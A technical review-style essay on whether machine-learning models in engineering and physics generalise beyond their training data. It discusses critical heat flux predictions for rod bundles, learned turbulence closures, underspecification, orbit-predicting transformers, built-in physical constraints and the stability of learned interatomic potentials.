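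|---|---|---|---|
| W-3 formula | – | 24.50% | 49.0% |
| Bowring formula | 32.51% | 36.89% | 64.6% |
| Lookup table | 11.86% | 23.47% | 45.7% |
| Direct model, local | 7.61% | 20.24% | 38.7% |
| Bowring hybrid, local | 7.71% | 28.67% | 56.7% |
| Lookup-table hybrid, local | 6.92% | 15.46% | 29.1% |
| Direct model, semilocal | 5.43% | 18.33% | 32.0% |
| Bowring hybrid, semilocal | 5.54% | 20.55% | 41.3% |
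| Lookup-table hybrid, semilocal | 5.05% | 21.76% | 43.2% |

An engineer who relied on the tube test would have picked the semilocal lookup-table hybrid, which had the lowest median error on tubes (5.05%). On bundles its error was 21.76%, and four of the other five learned models had lower errors. Its local counterpart had a higher error on tubes (6.92%) but the lowest of all on bundles (15.46%).

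The lookup table's own error roughly doubled, so only part of the rise comes from the learned corrections. The semilocal correction cut the table's median error by 57% on tubes but only 7% on bundles. The local correction kept most of its effect, cutting the error by 42% on tubes and 34% on bundles.

For the direct model and the Bowring hybrid, the semilocal version was more accurate on bundles as well as tubes, so leaving out the heated length does not always help. Each bundle result comes from one trained network, whereas the tube figures for learned models average 20 training runs. Some of the differences between models on bundles may therefore be due to chance.

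The tube errors may be a little too low, because the measurements come from 59 sources and a random split almost certainly put results from the same series of experiments in both the training and test data.

#### How far the bundles were from the training data

Furlong and colleagues compared the inputs in the two datasets before looking at the errors. In 67% of the bundle cases, every input was within the range of the tube data. Only 48.7% of the cases were inside the convex hull of the tube data for the four local inputs, and this fell to 35.6% when heated length was added. Every heated length in the bundle data was within the tube range, so the fall came entirely from new combinations of inputs. The hull percentages may be slightly low, because the hull was computed from only some of the tube points.

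Distances showed the same gap. With the inputs on a common scale, the median distance from a bundle case to the nearest tube measurement was 0.692 for the local inputs, compared with 0.024 between neighbouring tube measurements.

The channel diameter was the largest source of the difference. In about 33% of bundle cases it exceeded the largest value in the tube data, which accounts for essentially all the cases outside the single-input ranges. Its meaning had changed as well. For a bundle, engineers use the heated equivalent diameter,

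D = 4 × flow area / heated perimeter.

For a round tube, the equivalent diameter is the tube's diameter. For a channel between four rods that are 9.5 mm thick and have their centres 12.6 mm apart, it is 11.8 mm, even though the gaps between neighbouring rods are only 3.1 mm wide. The models therefore treat this channel like an 11.8 mm tube, although the two have very different shapes. Next to an unheated wall, the heated perimeter is smaller, so the equivalent diameter is larger.

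The study breaks down the errors by bundle size, heating pattern and flow conditions, but not by whether a case was inside the hull. So it does not show how much of the extra error came from unfamiliar inputs and how much came from physics that does not occur in tubes.

#### The case for the learned models

Despite these differences, five of the six learned models had a lower median error on bundles than all three traditional methods, including the W-3 formula, which was developed specifically for rod bundles. The local lookup-table hybrid had a median error about a third lower than the lookup table alone, and the lowest share of errors above 25%. Its accuracy was also fairly consistent across pressures, flow rates and steam contents, while the traditional methods tended to get worse at the extremes. The learned models needed testing because bundles were far from their training data, but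 that distance would not have justified rejecting them in favour of the older formulas.

The bundle errors also include errors in the computed flow. In a tube, a simple heat balance gives the conditions at the point of interest. In a bundle, CTF must calculate them, and the result depends heavily on a coefficient that sets how much turbulence mixes the flow between neighbouring channels. In one 5×5 bundle, changing this coefficient alone altered the ratio of critical to actual heat flux by more than 45%.

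The organisation behind the bundle data recommends a coefficient of 0.02, but its researchers chose that value to minimise the error of a particular critical heat flux formula. Such a value can compensate for the formula's mistakes and would give it an unfair advantage over other methods. Furlong and colleagues instead used a published relation derived from mixing experiments. They gave all nine methods the same computed flow, which makes the comparison fairer. But the data include no measurements of mixing, so nobody can separate the errors of the critical heat flux models from those of the flow calculation.

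The pilot study, *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, used a coefficient that earlier researchers had fitted to the same test bundle. Across eight experiments, the local lookup-table hybrid had an average error of 1.30% only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The average size of its errors was about 6.4%, compared with 21.3% for the lookup table. The hybrid overestimated critical heat flux, the dangerous direction, in six of the eight experiments, whereas every method's median error in the larger study was on the safe side. Eight experiments on one bundle are too few to show whether the fitted coefficient explains the hybrid's better accuracy.

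### Learned turbulence closures

Designers of aircraft, cars and turbines routinely simulate shapes that nobody has tested before, so a learned turbulence closure has to cope with new cases from the start. A closure is the part of a flow simulation that stands in for the effects of turbulent eddies. Computing every eddy is usually far too expensive, so engineers solve equations for the time-averaged flow. If U and V are the average velocities in two directions and u′ and v′ are the fluctuations around them, the average of the product is

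average of (U + u′)(V + v′) = UV + average of u′v′.

The last term is one component of the Reynolds stress, the momentum that eddies carry from one part of the flow to another. The averaged equations do not determine it, so engineers need a closure to estimate it from the average flow. The most common kind treats eddies as an extra viscosity ν_t. For a flow along a flat wall, this gives

average of u′v′ = −ν_t dU/dy,

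where y is the distance from the wall. According to Dehtyriov, MacArt and Sirignano (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows*, averaging makes simulations more than ten billion times cheaper. But simple closures often fail when the flow separates from a surface, as it does over a stalled wing. They also miss the weak circulation that turbulence causes in the corners of a square duct.

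Conventional closures do get some basic flows right, because their developers calibrated them to do so. The most important example is the law of the wall. Beyond a very thin layer next to a smooth wall, the average velocity follows

U⁺ = (1/κ) ln y⁺ + B,

with κ about 0.41 and B about 5. Here U⁺ is the velocity divided by the friction velocity u_τ, which is the square root of the wall's shear stress divided by the fluid's density. The scaled distance y⁺ is y u_τ/ν, where ν is the fluid's ordinary viscosity divided by its density. The law holds for many fluids, speeds and sizes, and a closure that violates it will give the wrong friction on even a flat plate.

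#### What researchers found in 2022

By 2022, learned closures could handle new variants of a familiar flow but not new types of flow. In *On the generalizability of machine-learning-assisted anisotropy mappings for predictive turbulence modelling*, McConkey, Yee and Lien (2022) trained three kinds of model on different sets of flows, including flow over hills, over bumps and through square ducts. A model trained on some hills worked well on a hill of another shape, but the mean squared error was about ten times as high on a new type of flow. They tested only the closure's output and did not run the closure inside a flow simulation.

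In July of that year, NASA held a symposium with just over 80 turbulence experts and organised a testing challenge. Rumsey and Coleman (2022) report the results in *NASA Symposium on Turbulence Modeling*. Participants had to apply the same closure to five kinds of flow: over a flat plate, through a channel, in a jet, over a hump on a wall and around an aerofoil. Seven groups submitted eight sets of results, most of them from learned closures.

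Most entries reproduced the law of the wall reasonably well, but some did not. The flow separates behind the hump and reattaches about 1.1 hump lengths from the hump's front. Standard closures typically predict reattachment too far downstream, between 1.2 and 1.3. Five entries predicted it before 1.2, but two of these placed it well upstream of the measured point. For the aerofoil at a steep angle, the predicted separation point ranged from 26% of the way along the upper surface to no separation at all. Entries that did best on one flow were sometimes worse on others.

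Rumsey and Coleman concluded that engineers who use these simulations had not yet got "anything usable or useful" from machine learning. They wanted closures that predict some difficult flows better and "do no harm" on basic ones. They suggested that falling back on a standard closure in unfamiliar conditions would probably be better than extrapolating a learned one.

*Turbulence Closure modeling with machine learning approaches* (Girimaji, 2023) gives a physical reason for the slow progress. Small eddies behave similarly in most flows, but large ones depend on the object's shape and can change abruptly with the Reynolds number. Data from flow around one shape may therefore contain little information about the large eddies around another.

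A second reason is that most closures use only local properties of the average flow, and the same local values can occur with different Reynolds stresses, even within one channel. Li, Bin and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating basic RANS calibrations in existing machine-learned turbulence modeling*, found that a scaled velocity gradient used by one network has the same value at a point near the wall and at another further out. The correct outputs at these two points differ, so the network can only produce a compromise between them. In the Ben-David bound, such a closure has a large λ, which more training data of the same kind will not reduce.

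#### Preserving what older closures get right

Li and colleagues examined a possible remedy, which is to make learned closures preserve the basic calibrations of conventional ones. They trained three methods on channel flows with friction Reynolds numbers from 180 to 2,000 and tested them at 180, 395 and 5,200.

One network predicted the directional pattern of the Reynolds stress more accurately but made the predicted average velocity less accurate, even in a flow from the training data. Another network, which corrects the stress from a conventional closure, made the predicted velocity more accurate at friction Reynolds numbers of 180 and 395 but less accurate at 5,200, because small errors in the stress added up when the researchers computed the velocity from it.

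The most robust method was field inversion and machine learning. It adjusts a term inside a conventional closure until the simulated velocity matches the data, then trains a network to reproduce the adjustment. When the closure already followed the law of the wall, the adjustment changed the velocity little and slightly improved it near the wall at all three Reynolds numbers. Li and colleagues then applied one of these adjusted closures to two new flows. The adjustment left the results unchanged for flow over a step and made them slightly worse for two streams mixing.

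When the original closure lacked a proper treatment of the wall, the same method also brought the velocity closer to the data, but it did not reproduce the correct layers of the flow. Training on channel data was therefore not enough for the model to learn the law of the wall reliably. It seems safer to start from a closure that already satisfies the law and limit how much the learned part can change. This mainly prevents harm, and the closure is worth using only if it also improves predictions for difficult flows.

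#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified data-driven turbulence model through multi-objective learning*, combined such protection with more varied training data. They collected 36 flows and used an automatic method to choose nine representative ones for training. The method compared the flows by their local properties rather than their shapes. They also built the law of the wall and other known limits into the closure, and penalised large departures from a conventional closure.

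On the flows left out of training, the resulting closure was at least as accurate as the conventional one. It improved predictions of flow over hills, in ducts and around a simplified aircraft at steep angles. For a simplified car it was no better at predicting separation, and in a three-dimensional diffuser it still predicted separation in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues then trained a small additional correction on three flows chosen because they resembled the diffuser. This largely fixed the diffuser prediction, but accuracy on unrelated flows fell slightly, in some cases below that of the conventional closure. The researchers aimed for good results only within the range of local conditions in the training flows, rather than for a universal closure.

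*Generalizable turbulence closures across bluff-body shapes by PINN-based solver-agnostic training* (2026) tests closures on shapes absent from their training data. The study used six blunt shapes, including a circular cylinder and a triangle, and trained each closure on five before testing it on the sixth. Averaged over the six tests, all four learned closures were more accurate than a standard one for every flow property compared. Closures that used information from the surrounding flow did better behind the cylinder than one that used only local values, which is consistent with the argument about ambiguous local inputs.

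The strongest evidence of transfer to a new type of flow comes from Dehtyriov and colleagues. In their closure, a neural network sets only a few uncertain parameters, while an equation derived from the physics of turbulence determines the form of the Reynolds stress. They trained the network inside the flow solver, so it learned from the imperfect flows it would be given in use. The closure was trained only on square ducts, where the flow stays attached to the walls. When it predicted separated flow over hills, its error was 4.6 times smaller than a conventional closure's, and it was about as accurate as a version trained on hills.

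They compared it with six other learned methods, none of which improved on the conventional closure for both ducts and hills. One of the six had the same physical structure but was not trained inside the solver, and another was trained inside the solver but had a less physical structure, so neither feature was enough by itself. Its success on both flows goes well beyond what learned closures could do in 2022, but ducts and hills are still simple benchmarks, and an aircraft or turbine combines many kinds of flow.

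A shared benchmark now makes such claims easier to compare. *The Closure Challenge* (McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) sets eight test flows, four over hills, three through ducts and one over NASA's hump. The first three entries had average velocity errors of 6.0%, 6.2% and 7.8%. The paper gives no score for a conventional closure, so these figures do not show how much the entries improve on current practice. Developers may train on anything except the test flows, including other hills and ducts, so most of the score reflects new variants of familiar flows. To demonstrate transfer to a new type of flow, a developer would have to leave all flows of that type out of training.

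## Can a model predict well and still have the physics wrong?

It can, and a pendulum is enough to show how. The usual formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing out and back ignores the size of the swing:

T₀ = 2π √(L/g),

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The true period grows with the amplitude θ, the largest angle from the vertical. With θ in radians,

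T = T₀ (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …).

At an amplitude of 10 degrees, the true period is 0.19% longer than the small-angle period T₀. For a pendulum one metre long, that is about 4 milliseconds, too little to notice when timing a single swing with a stopwatch. At 90 degrees, the true period is 18% longer.

Data from small swings barely distinguish the two laws, and they can even favour a much worse one. Suppose a flexible model fitted to swings of up to 10 degrees gives the period as T₀(1 + 2θ⁴). Its error in that range is at most 0.05%, so it beats the usual formula on any accurate test there. The table gives the period as a multiple of T₀.

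| Amplitude | True period | Usual formula | Fourth-power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.0005 | 1 | 1.0001 |
| 10° | 1.0019 | 1 | 1.0019 |
| 30° | 1.017 | 1 | 1.150 |
| 90° | 1.180 | 1 | 13.2 |

The fourth-power law is wrong by a factor of 11 at 90 degrees. Adding more small swings to the test set would make the law seem better supported without revealing this error.

### Many models can fit the same data

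D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similarly low held-out error. Which model the developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The statistician Leo Breiman described the underlying problem in 2001 as the Rashomon effect, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026).

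Underspecification can occur even when the equations are right. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model, where each infected person infects others at a rate β per day and stays infectious for τ days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/τ, so early case counts reveal only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and τ = 10 and with β = 0.7 and τ = 2. But the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% in the first case and 5% in the second. The paper shows two fits to the same early data that predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. Separately measuring how long patients stay infectious would help choose between such fits, while more early case counts would add little.

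D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The networks that did best on ordinary images were not reliably the best on pixelated ones, so a developer could not have picked the more robust networks by their test scores. Underspecification explains the spread between the networks, but most of the fall in accuracy was common to all 50 and is ordinary failure under distribution shift.

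*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates that the true error rate of standard image classifiers varies between random seeds by only about 0.03 percentage points on images from the training distribution. The differences between seeds are larger on images from another distribution.

*Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models* (2025) describes a neural network that estimates the effects of ocean eddies too small for the simulation to resolve. Its accuracy on stored data hardly depended on the random seed used in training. When the network ran inside a simplified ocean model, however, the size of its effect on the average currents varied by up to 50% between seeds. This sensitivity was not apparent in a global ocean model.

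*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) reports that five copies of one surrogate, differing only in seed, ran for 13 to 29 steps before the simulation crashed. In contrast, *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes two versions of a learned climate model, each trained with four seeds. Errors in the long-term averages varied by less than 20% between seeds, and all eight models ran stably for 1,000 simulated years.

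Retraining with a few seeds is therefore a useful check, and it often takes little compute. If the retrained models disagree in the conditions of interest, the data do not determine the answer there. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the models may share the same mistake. For example, every fit of the usual pendulum formula gives nearly the same wrong period at 90 degrees.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

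The best-known experiment on this question uses planets, for which the correct physics is not in doubt. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover, such as the path of a rocket.

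In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

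The researchers then examined the network's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule it tends to adopt when it has few data to learn from. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily pick up new quantities that depend on a planet's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Their method, the inductive bias probe, works as follows:

1. Create 100 small datasets. In each one, the output is a different simple function of the state.
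2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new task. Call the copies f₁ to f₁₀₀.
3. For pairs of new orbits a and b, measure how far apart the copies' predictions are: d(a, b) = average over k of [fₖ(a) − fₖ(b)]².
4. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

If the network relied on the state, d would be small for pairs the oracle treats as similar and large for pairs it treats as different. But d matched the oracle poorly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

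For a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force. A planet's orbit around a much heavier star does not reveal the planet's own mass, so they included two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise the network's predictions.

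The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search found the correct law all five times when run on the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. But the five formulas describe the predictions of a single fine-tuned network, so it may be safer to say that no simple law fits those predictions.

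Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a model can predict accurately without correctly representing the underlying system. Networks trained on game records almost always predicted legal moves. When researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often placed pieces wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training on the next move does little to make a network distinguish between positions that lead to the same moves.

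### Which design choices change the result

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, fitting only a linear formula that predicts the force from the network's internal values. On 50 test sets outside the training conditions, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear formula applied directly to the positions reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network's own computation. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained only one value for the star's mass. Internal values that had tracked speed and distance from the star tracked them less well after fine-tuning.

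This weakens the claim that the network learned nothing about forces. But the readout still had an average error of about 25%, and a quantity can be readable from a network's internal values without the network using it to make predictions. An engineer who fine-tunes such a network would also get the bad forces, whatever the network contained before.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues accept the original finding in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) and trace it to three design choices. The first is how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear readout of the labels' internal representations recovered only 86% of the variation in true position. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves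 instead.

With plain coordinates, small errors also built up as the network used its own predictions as inputs, often sending the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the inputs during training made the network much more robust. With the right amount of noise, coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for every size of training set.

The most important choice turned out to be how many past positions the network could see. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

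next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

A network given only the last two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue it. With two positions, linear readouts recovered 99.9% of the variation in force but only about 90% of the variation in the shape of the ellipse. With a hundred, they recovered about 90% for force and 99.8% for the ellipse.

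Liu and colleagues describe these restrictions as minimal, but limiting the network to two positions builds in a good deal of Newton's theory. All their simulated planets also orbited a star of the same mass. If the mass varied, two positions would not determine the acceleration.

Results on the latest version of the force test have improved, but the problem remains unsolved. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine versions of an orbit transformer on 25 force values per orbit. They scored the predicted force direction on a scale where 1 means it matches the true direction and 0 means it is at a right angle to it. The plain version averaged 0.34. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and an extra training target based on the planet's motion, reached 0.54. The scores for each version come from only one original training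 run.

Networks can also recover a correct physical relation without being trained on physical labels. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) examines one such network, trained on simulated positions and velocities. The frequencies in its internal values varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 in Kepler's third law. But this law describes the shape and timing of orbits, and a model that just fits ellipses could satisfy it too.

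### Building physics into a model

Since data alone may not pick out the right law, developers often add known physics. One way is a soft constraint, which is a penalty in the training loss:

training loss = error on the data + λ × violation of the physical law.

The violation might be the average imbalance of mass at a set of chosen points, and λ sets its weight. A soft constraint does not guarantee that the model satisfies the physics, because training balances the two terms against each other. Some violation usually remains, and it can be larger away from the chosen points. The penalty can also make training harder. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) cites studies in which networks trained with such penalties drifted away from the equation they were supposed to satisfy.

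A hard constraint builds the law into the model's structure, so that no choice of weights can break it. Suppose a surrogate divides a pipe with closed ends into cells and predicts only the flow across each boundary between neighbours. The mass in each cell then changes by

new mass = old mass + flow in from the left − flow out to the right.

The mass that leaves one cell enters the next, so the flows cancel across all cells and the total mass stays the same apart from rounding error. Roohi expects this approach to become standard for surrogates of rarefied gas flow and argues that penalties should no longer be the main way to make these surrogates physically consistent.

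The guarantee covers only the law that the developers built in. If the surrogate predicted zero flow everywhere, it would conserve mass perfectly while nothing moved. The pendulum gives a less obvious example. Suppose a model computes the angular acceleration as the negative slope of a learned function V(θ), where θ is now the angle at each moment. The quantity

E = ½ (angular velocity)² + V(θ)

then stays constant, whatever V is, because each change in the first term cancels the change in the second. The correct choice is V = (g/L)(1 − cos θ). If the model instead learns V = (g/L)θ²/2, which is almost identical for small angles, it conserves its energy exactly and still gives a period 15% too short at 90 degrees.

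Christou and colleagues found that one model can conserve energy much better than another while predicting motion only slightly more accurately. They trained networks to predict the motion of simulated pendulums and springs from images, and some versions computed the motion from a learned energy function, as above. For a simple pendulum, the energy version's average error in the angle over 400 steps was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a network that predicted image features instead. But the energy version had also been trained on extra acceleration data, so the researchers compared it with a version trained on the same data without an energy function. The energy version's angle error was only 13% lower than that version's, although its energy drifted 39 times less. For the spring, its energy drift was about ten times lower and its position error was practically the same.

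Their orbit experiments had a similar outcome. Training the transformer to predict angular momentum as well, a soft form of guidance, cut its average position error from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units over five runs (one astronomical unit is roughly the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Angular momentum should stay constant along an orbit, but the drift in its predictions only halved in the original three runs. In another comparison, a component that made the predicted motion rotate correctly with the solar system reduced the position error by about two thirds but increased the drift in angular momentum by a third.

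Built-in laws do not supply missing facts about the system either. When Christou and colleagues lengthened the rod of a damped pendulum without giving the model the new length, its error in acceleration rose from 0.41 to 2.74 radians per second squared, still far below the 9.91 of the network without built-in mechanics. A wrong constraint can do harm, since a model forced to conserve energy cannot describe a pendulum slowed by air resistance.

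Constraints are most useful for properties that are certain and that a model would not learn from the data alone. *Online learning in idealized ocean gyres* (2024) describes a learned part of an ocean model that failed a basic symmetry test. The equations of the flow keep the same form under a certain transformation, but the learned part's results changed when the transformation was applied, and the simulation became unstable or less accurate. A network with that symmetry built in could not have failed the test.

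Even so, an unconstrained network sometimes does well. In *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026), a carefully designed convolutional network (a type commonly used for images) preserved quantities such as mass and energy better than competing designs, including in conditions moderately different from its training data. Christou and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons in which stronger physical assumptions did not consistently improve predictions.

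### Does the mechanism matter if the numbers are right?

Engineers have long relied on formulas and tables that do not describe the physical mechanism correctly, such as the lookup tables for critical heat flux. If a learned model is accurate throughout the range in which engineers have validated it, it may seem unfair to require correct physics as well. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, raises the same objection about science in general, suggesting that the public pays for research because of its benefits and would probably accept good predictions without understanding.

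The experiments offer this view some support. In Liu and colleagues' study, the network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that computed forces, because a fit to a hundred positions is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested networks pretrained on many tables, most of them artificial. These networks were generally more accurate than conventional methods on data generated from 316 physical equations, although none had been trained on a physical law or seemed to use physical units.

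A correct mechanism does not guarantee good predictions either, as the epidemic model shows. All physical models are also wrong somewhere. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) argues that such errors are inherent to physics rather than a fault of machine learning, and that physicists' existing methods for finding them also apply to learned models.

The objection is right for a large share of engineering work. If new cases lie within a well-sampled range, nothing important has changed since the measurements, and the model predicts the quantity of interest, then its accuracy on independent measurements is what matters. The usual pendulum formula is adequate for swings of a few degrees when an error of 0.2% does not matter.

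But networks are harder to check than older formulas. Engineers can plot a formula with two inputs and a few constants in full and see where it starts to behave strangely. They can't do this for a network with 20 inputs and millions of weights, and having so many inputs also makes its validated range harder to define. Engineers also have decades of experience with where the old formulas fail.

A model's mechanism matters most when engineers use the model outside the conditions covered by its data. Tenachi and colleagues gave four networks measurements of an oscillation that gradually dies away and had them extrapolate it. All four reproduced the oscillation where they had data but stopped matching it within about half a period beyond that range. Anyone who knew the equation could have continued the oscillation indefinitely.

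Having the physics wrong also matters when something that was constant in the data changes. Timing pendulums only on Earth doesn't show how the period depends on g, so a model fitted to those timings would predict the same period on the Moon, where the true period is about two and a half times as long. Similarly, an ellipse fitted to a spacecraft's past positions no longer predicts its path once the engine fires, whereas a model based on forces can add the thrust.

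A correct mechanism also supports predictions that a model was not trained to make. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts two ways of predicting where Mars will appear in the sky. One fits smooth curves to its past positions as seen from Earth. The other works out the orbits of Earth and Mars and derives the view from them. Both can match the observations, but only the second could also predict where Mars would appear from another planet. The orbit transformer showed the first method's weakness when the researchers tested it on forces instead of positions.

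A model that predicts well but has the physics wrong is probably most dangerous in design work, where engineers use it to decide what to change. Suppose a laboratory timed pendulums and always hung heavier weights on longer strings. A model could then predict the period from the weight alone and pass every test on that laboratory's data. An engineer who wanted a shorter period might follow the model and fit a lighter weight, but the period would stay the same. Timing two different weights on the same string would expose the mistake.

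## Why can using a model expose errors that its test set missed?

Developers choose a test set before anyone uses the model, but use can change which inputs the model receives. When a simulation advances step by step, each prediction becomes part of the next input, so small errors can carry the simulation into states that the data do not cover. When engineers search for a better design, they keep the candidates with the best predicted performance, and some of those rank highly only because the model overestimates their performance.

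### How errors accumulate

Suppose a learned model predicts the state of a system one time step ahead, with an error of at most ε. Suppose also that the real system multiplies any small difference between two states by at most L in each step. If eₙ is the simulation's error after n steps, then

eₙ ≤ L eₙ₋₁ + ε,

because the old error grows by at most the factor L and the model adds a new error of at most ε. Starting from the correct state, this gives

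eₙ ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

If L is 0.9, the system damps old errors and the total error never exceeds 10ε. After 100 steps, the upper bound is 100ε if L is 1 and about 2,600ε if L is 1.05. A one-step error that is harmless in one system can therefore ruin the predictions in another.

The calculation also assumes that ε holds for the states the simulation reaches, but a test set measures the error only on states from the data. Once the simulation drifts away from the data, each new error may be larger than the test error, which would make the drift speed up.

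Turbulence researchers distinguish two kinds of test for this reason. In an a priori test, the model makes a single prediction from inputs taken from reference data. In an a posteriori test, the model runs inside the whole simulation and the researchers examine the result. Ordinary held-out error is an a priori measure. The two tests can give conflicting results, as with the turbulence closure that predicted the stress pattern more accurately but made the average velocity less accurate.

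Feedback does not always make a model unstable. The learned climate models described earlier used their own output as input for 1,000 simulated years and remained stable, though only a long run could establish that.

### Energies, forces and moving atoms

Learned interatomic potentials show the effects of feedback clearly, because a single simulation may use one millions of times. An interatomic potential takes the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms and returns their total energy E. The force on atom i is the downhill slope of the energy,

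Fᵢ = −∂E/∂xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the atom's position. For two atoms joined by a spring-like bond, the energy is ½k(r − r₀)², where r is the distance between them, r₀ is the distance at rest and k is the stiffness. The force is then −k(r − r₀), which pulls the atoms together when the bond is stretched and pushes them apart when it is compressed.

A molecular dynamics simulation calculates the force on every atom, uses Newton's second law to move the atoms a tiny distance, and recalculates the forces at the new positions. One step usually covers about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating a nanosecond takes around a million steps. Engineers use these simulations to estimate properties such as how fast lithium ions move through a battery material.

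The reference energies and forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that is accurate but slow. *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) explains that traditional formulas can handle far more atoms but seldom describe a specific material accurately. Learned potentials are nearly as accurate as DFT and require much less computation. Their energy errors typically range from a few to a few tens of millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, often about a tenth of the error of a traditional formula.

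The data for a learned potential normally come from simulations of the material in realistic states. These data contain few examples of atoms that are almost touching, because atoms repel each other strongly at short range. If the potential wrongly predicts attraction at these distances, a test set drawn from the same data may not reveal the error, but a simulation may collapse if two atoms get too close even once. Some developers guard against this by adding a known formula for short-range repulsion.

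### Accurate forces and unstable simulations

In 2022, researchers still judged most learned potentials by their force error on held-out configurations. In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) also used the potentials to simulate small organic molecules, water, a short peptide and a solid that conducts lithium ions. For each organic molecule, they measured the force error on 10,000 configurations and then ran five simulations of 600,000 steps.

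They checked whether each simulation stayed physically plausible and gave the right averages, such as the usual spacing between atoms and, for water and the solid, the speed of diffusion. They did not expect it to reproduce the exact path of every atom. The potentials with the lowest force errors were not reliably the best by these measures. Some predicted extreme forces in states missing from the data, and the simulation became unstable.

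The same problem appears in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues, 2026), which compares five kinds of potential trained on a cadmium selenide nanocrystal with 149 atoms, including chlorine atoms that coat its surface. All the original data came from one DFT simulation at 300 kelvin, which covered 7.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in 3,000 steps. The researchers trained the potentials on 1,000 of the resulting configurations and held out the other 2,000.

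They then tried to run a one-nanosecond simulation with each potential, over 130 times as long as the DFT simulation. They called a run stable if it finished without a numerical failure or triggering preset checks on the crystal's shape and the size of the forces. The force errors in the table are for the network size used in these runs, before the researchers added any data.

| Potential | Force error (meV/Å) | Time per step (ms) | Configurations added later | Result |
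|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | 12 | 95 | Unstable |
| MACE | 24 | 66 | 34 | Stable for 1 ns |
| NequIP | 28 | 18 | 0 | Stable for 1 ns |
| PaiNN | 34 | 11 | 100 | Unstable |
| SchNet | 89 | 6 | Several rounds | Failed within 40 ps |

Allegro had by far the lowest force error but never became stable. NequIP had more than twice the error, yet ran for the whole nanosecond without extra data.

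The researchers trained ten copies of each potential that failed at first and looked for configurations in the simulation where the copies' predictions differed. They calculated the correct forces for some of these configurations with DFT, added them to the training data and retrained. The new data cover states that the potential reaches through its own errors, which an ordinary training set lacks. Retraining stabilised MACE with only 34 new configurations, but 95 were not enough for Allegro.

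Force error still identified the worst model, SchNet, which had the largest error and failed soonest. But an engineer who chose by force error alone would have picked Allegro. The held-out configurations were also weak evidence because they came from the same short simulation as the training data, and many must have been very similar to it.

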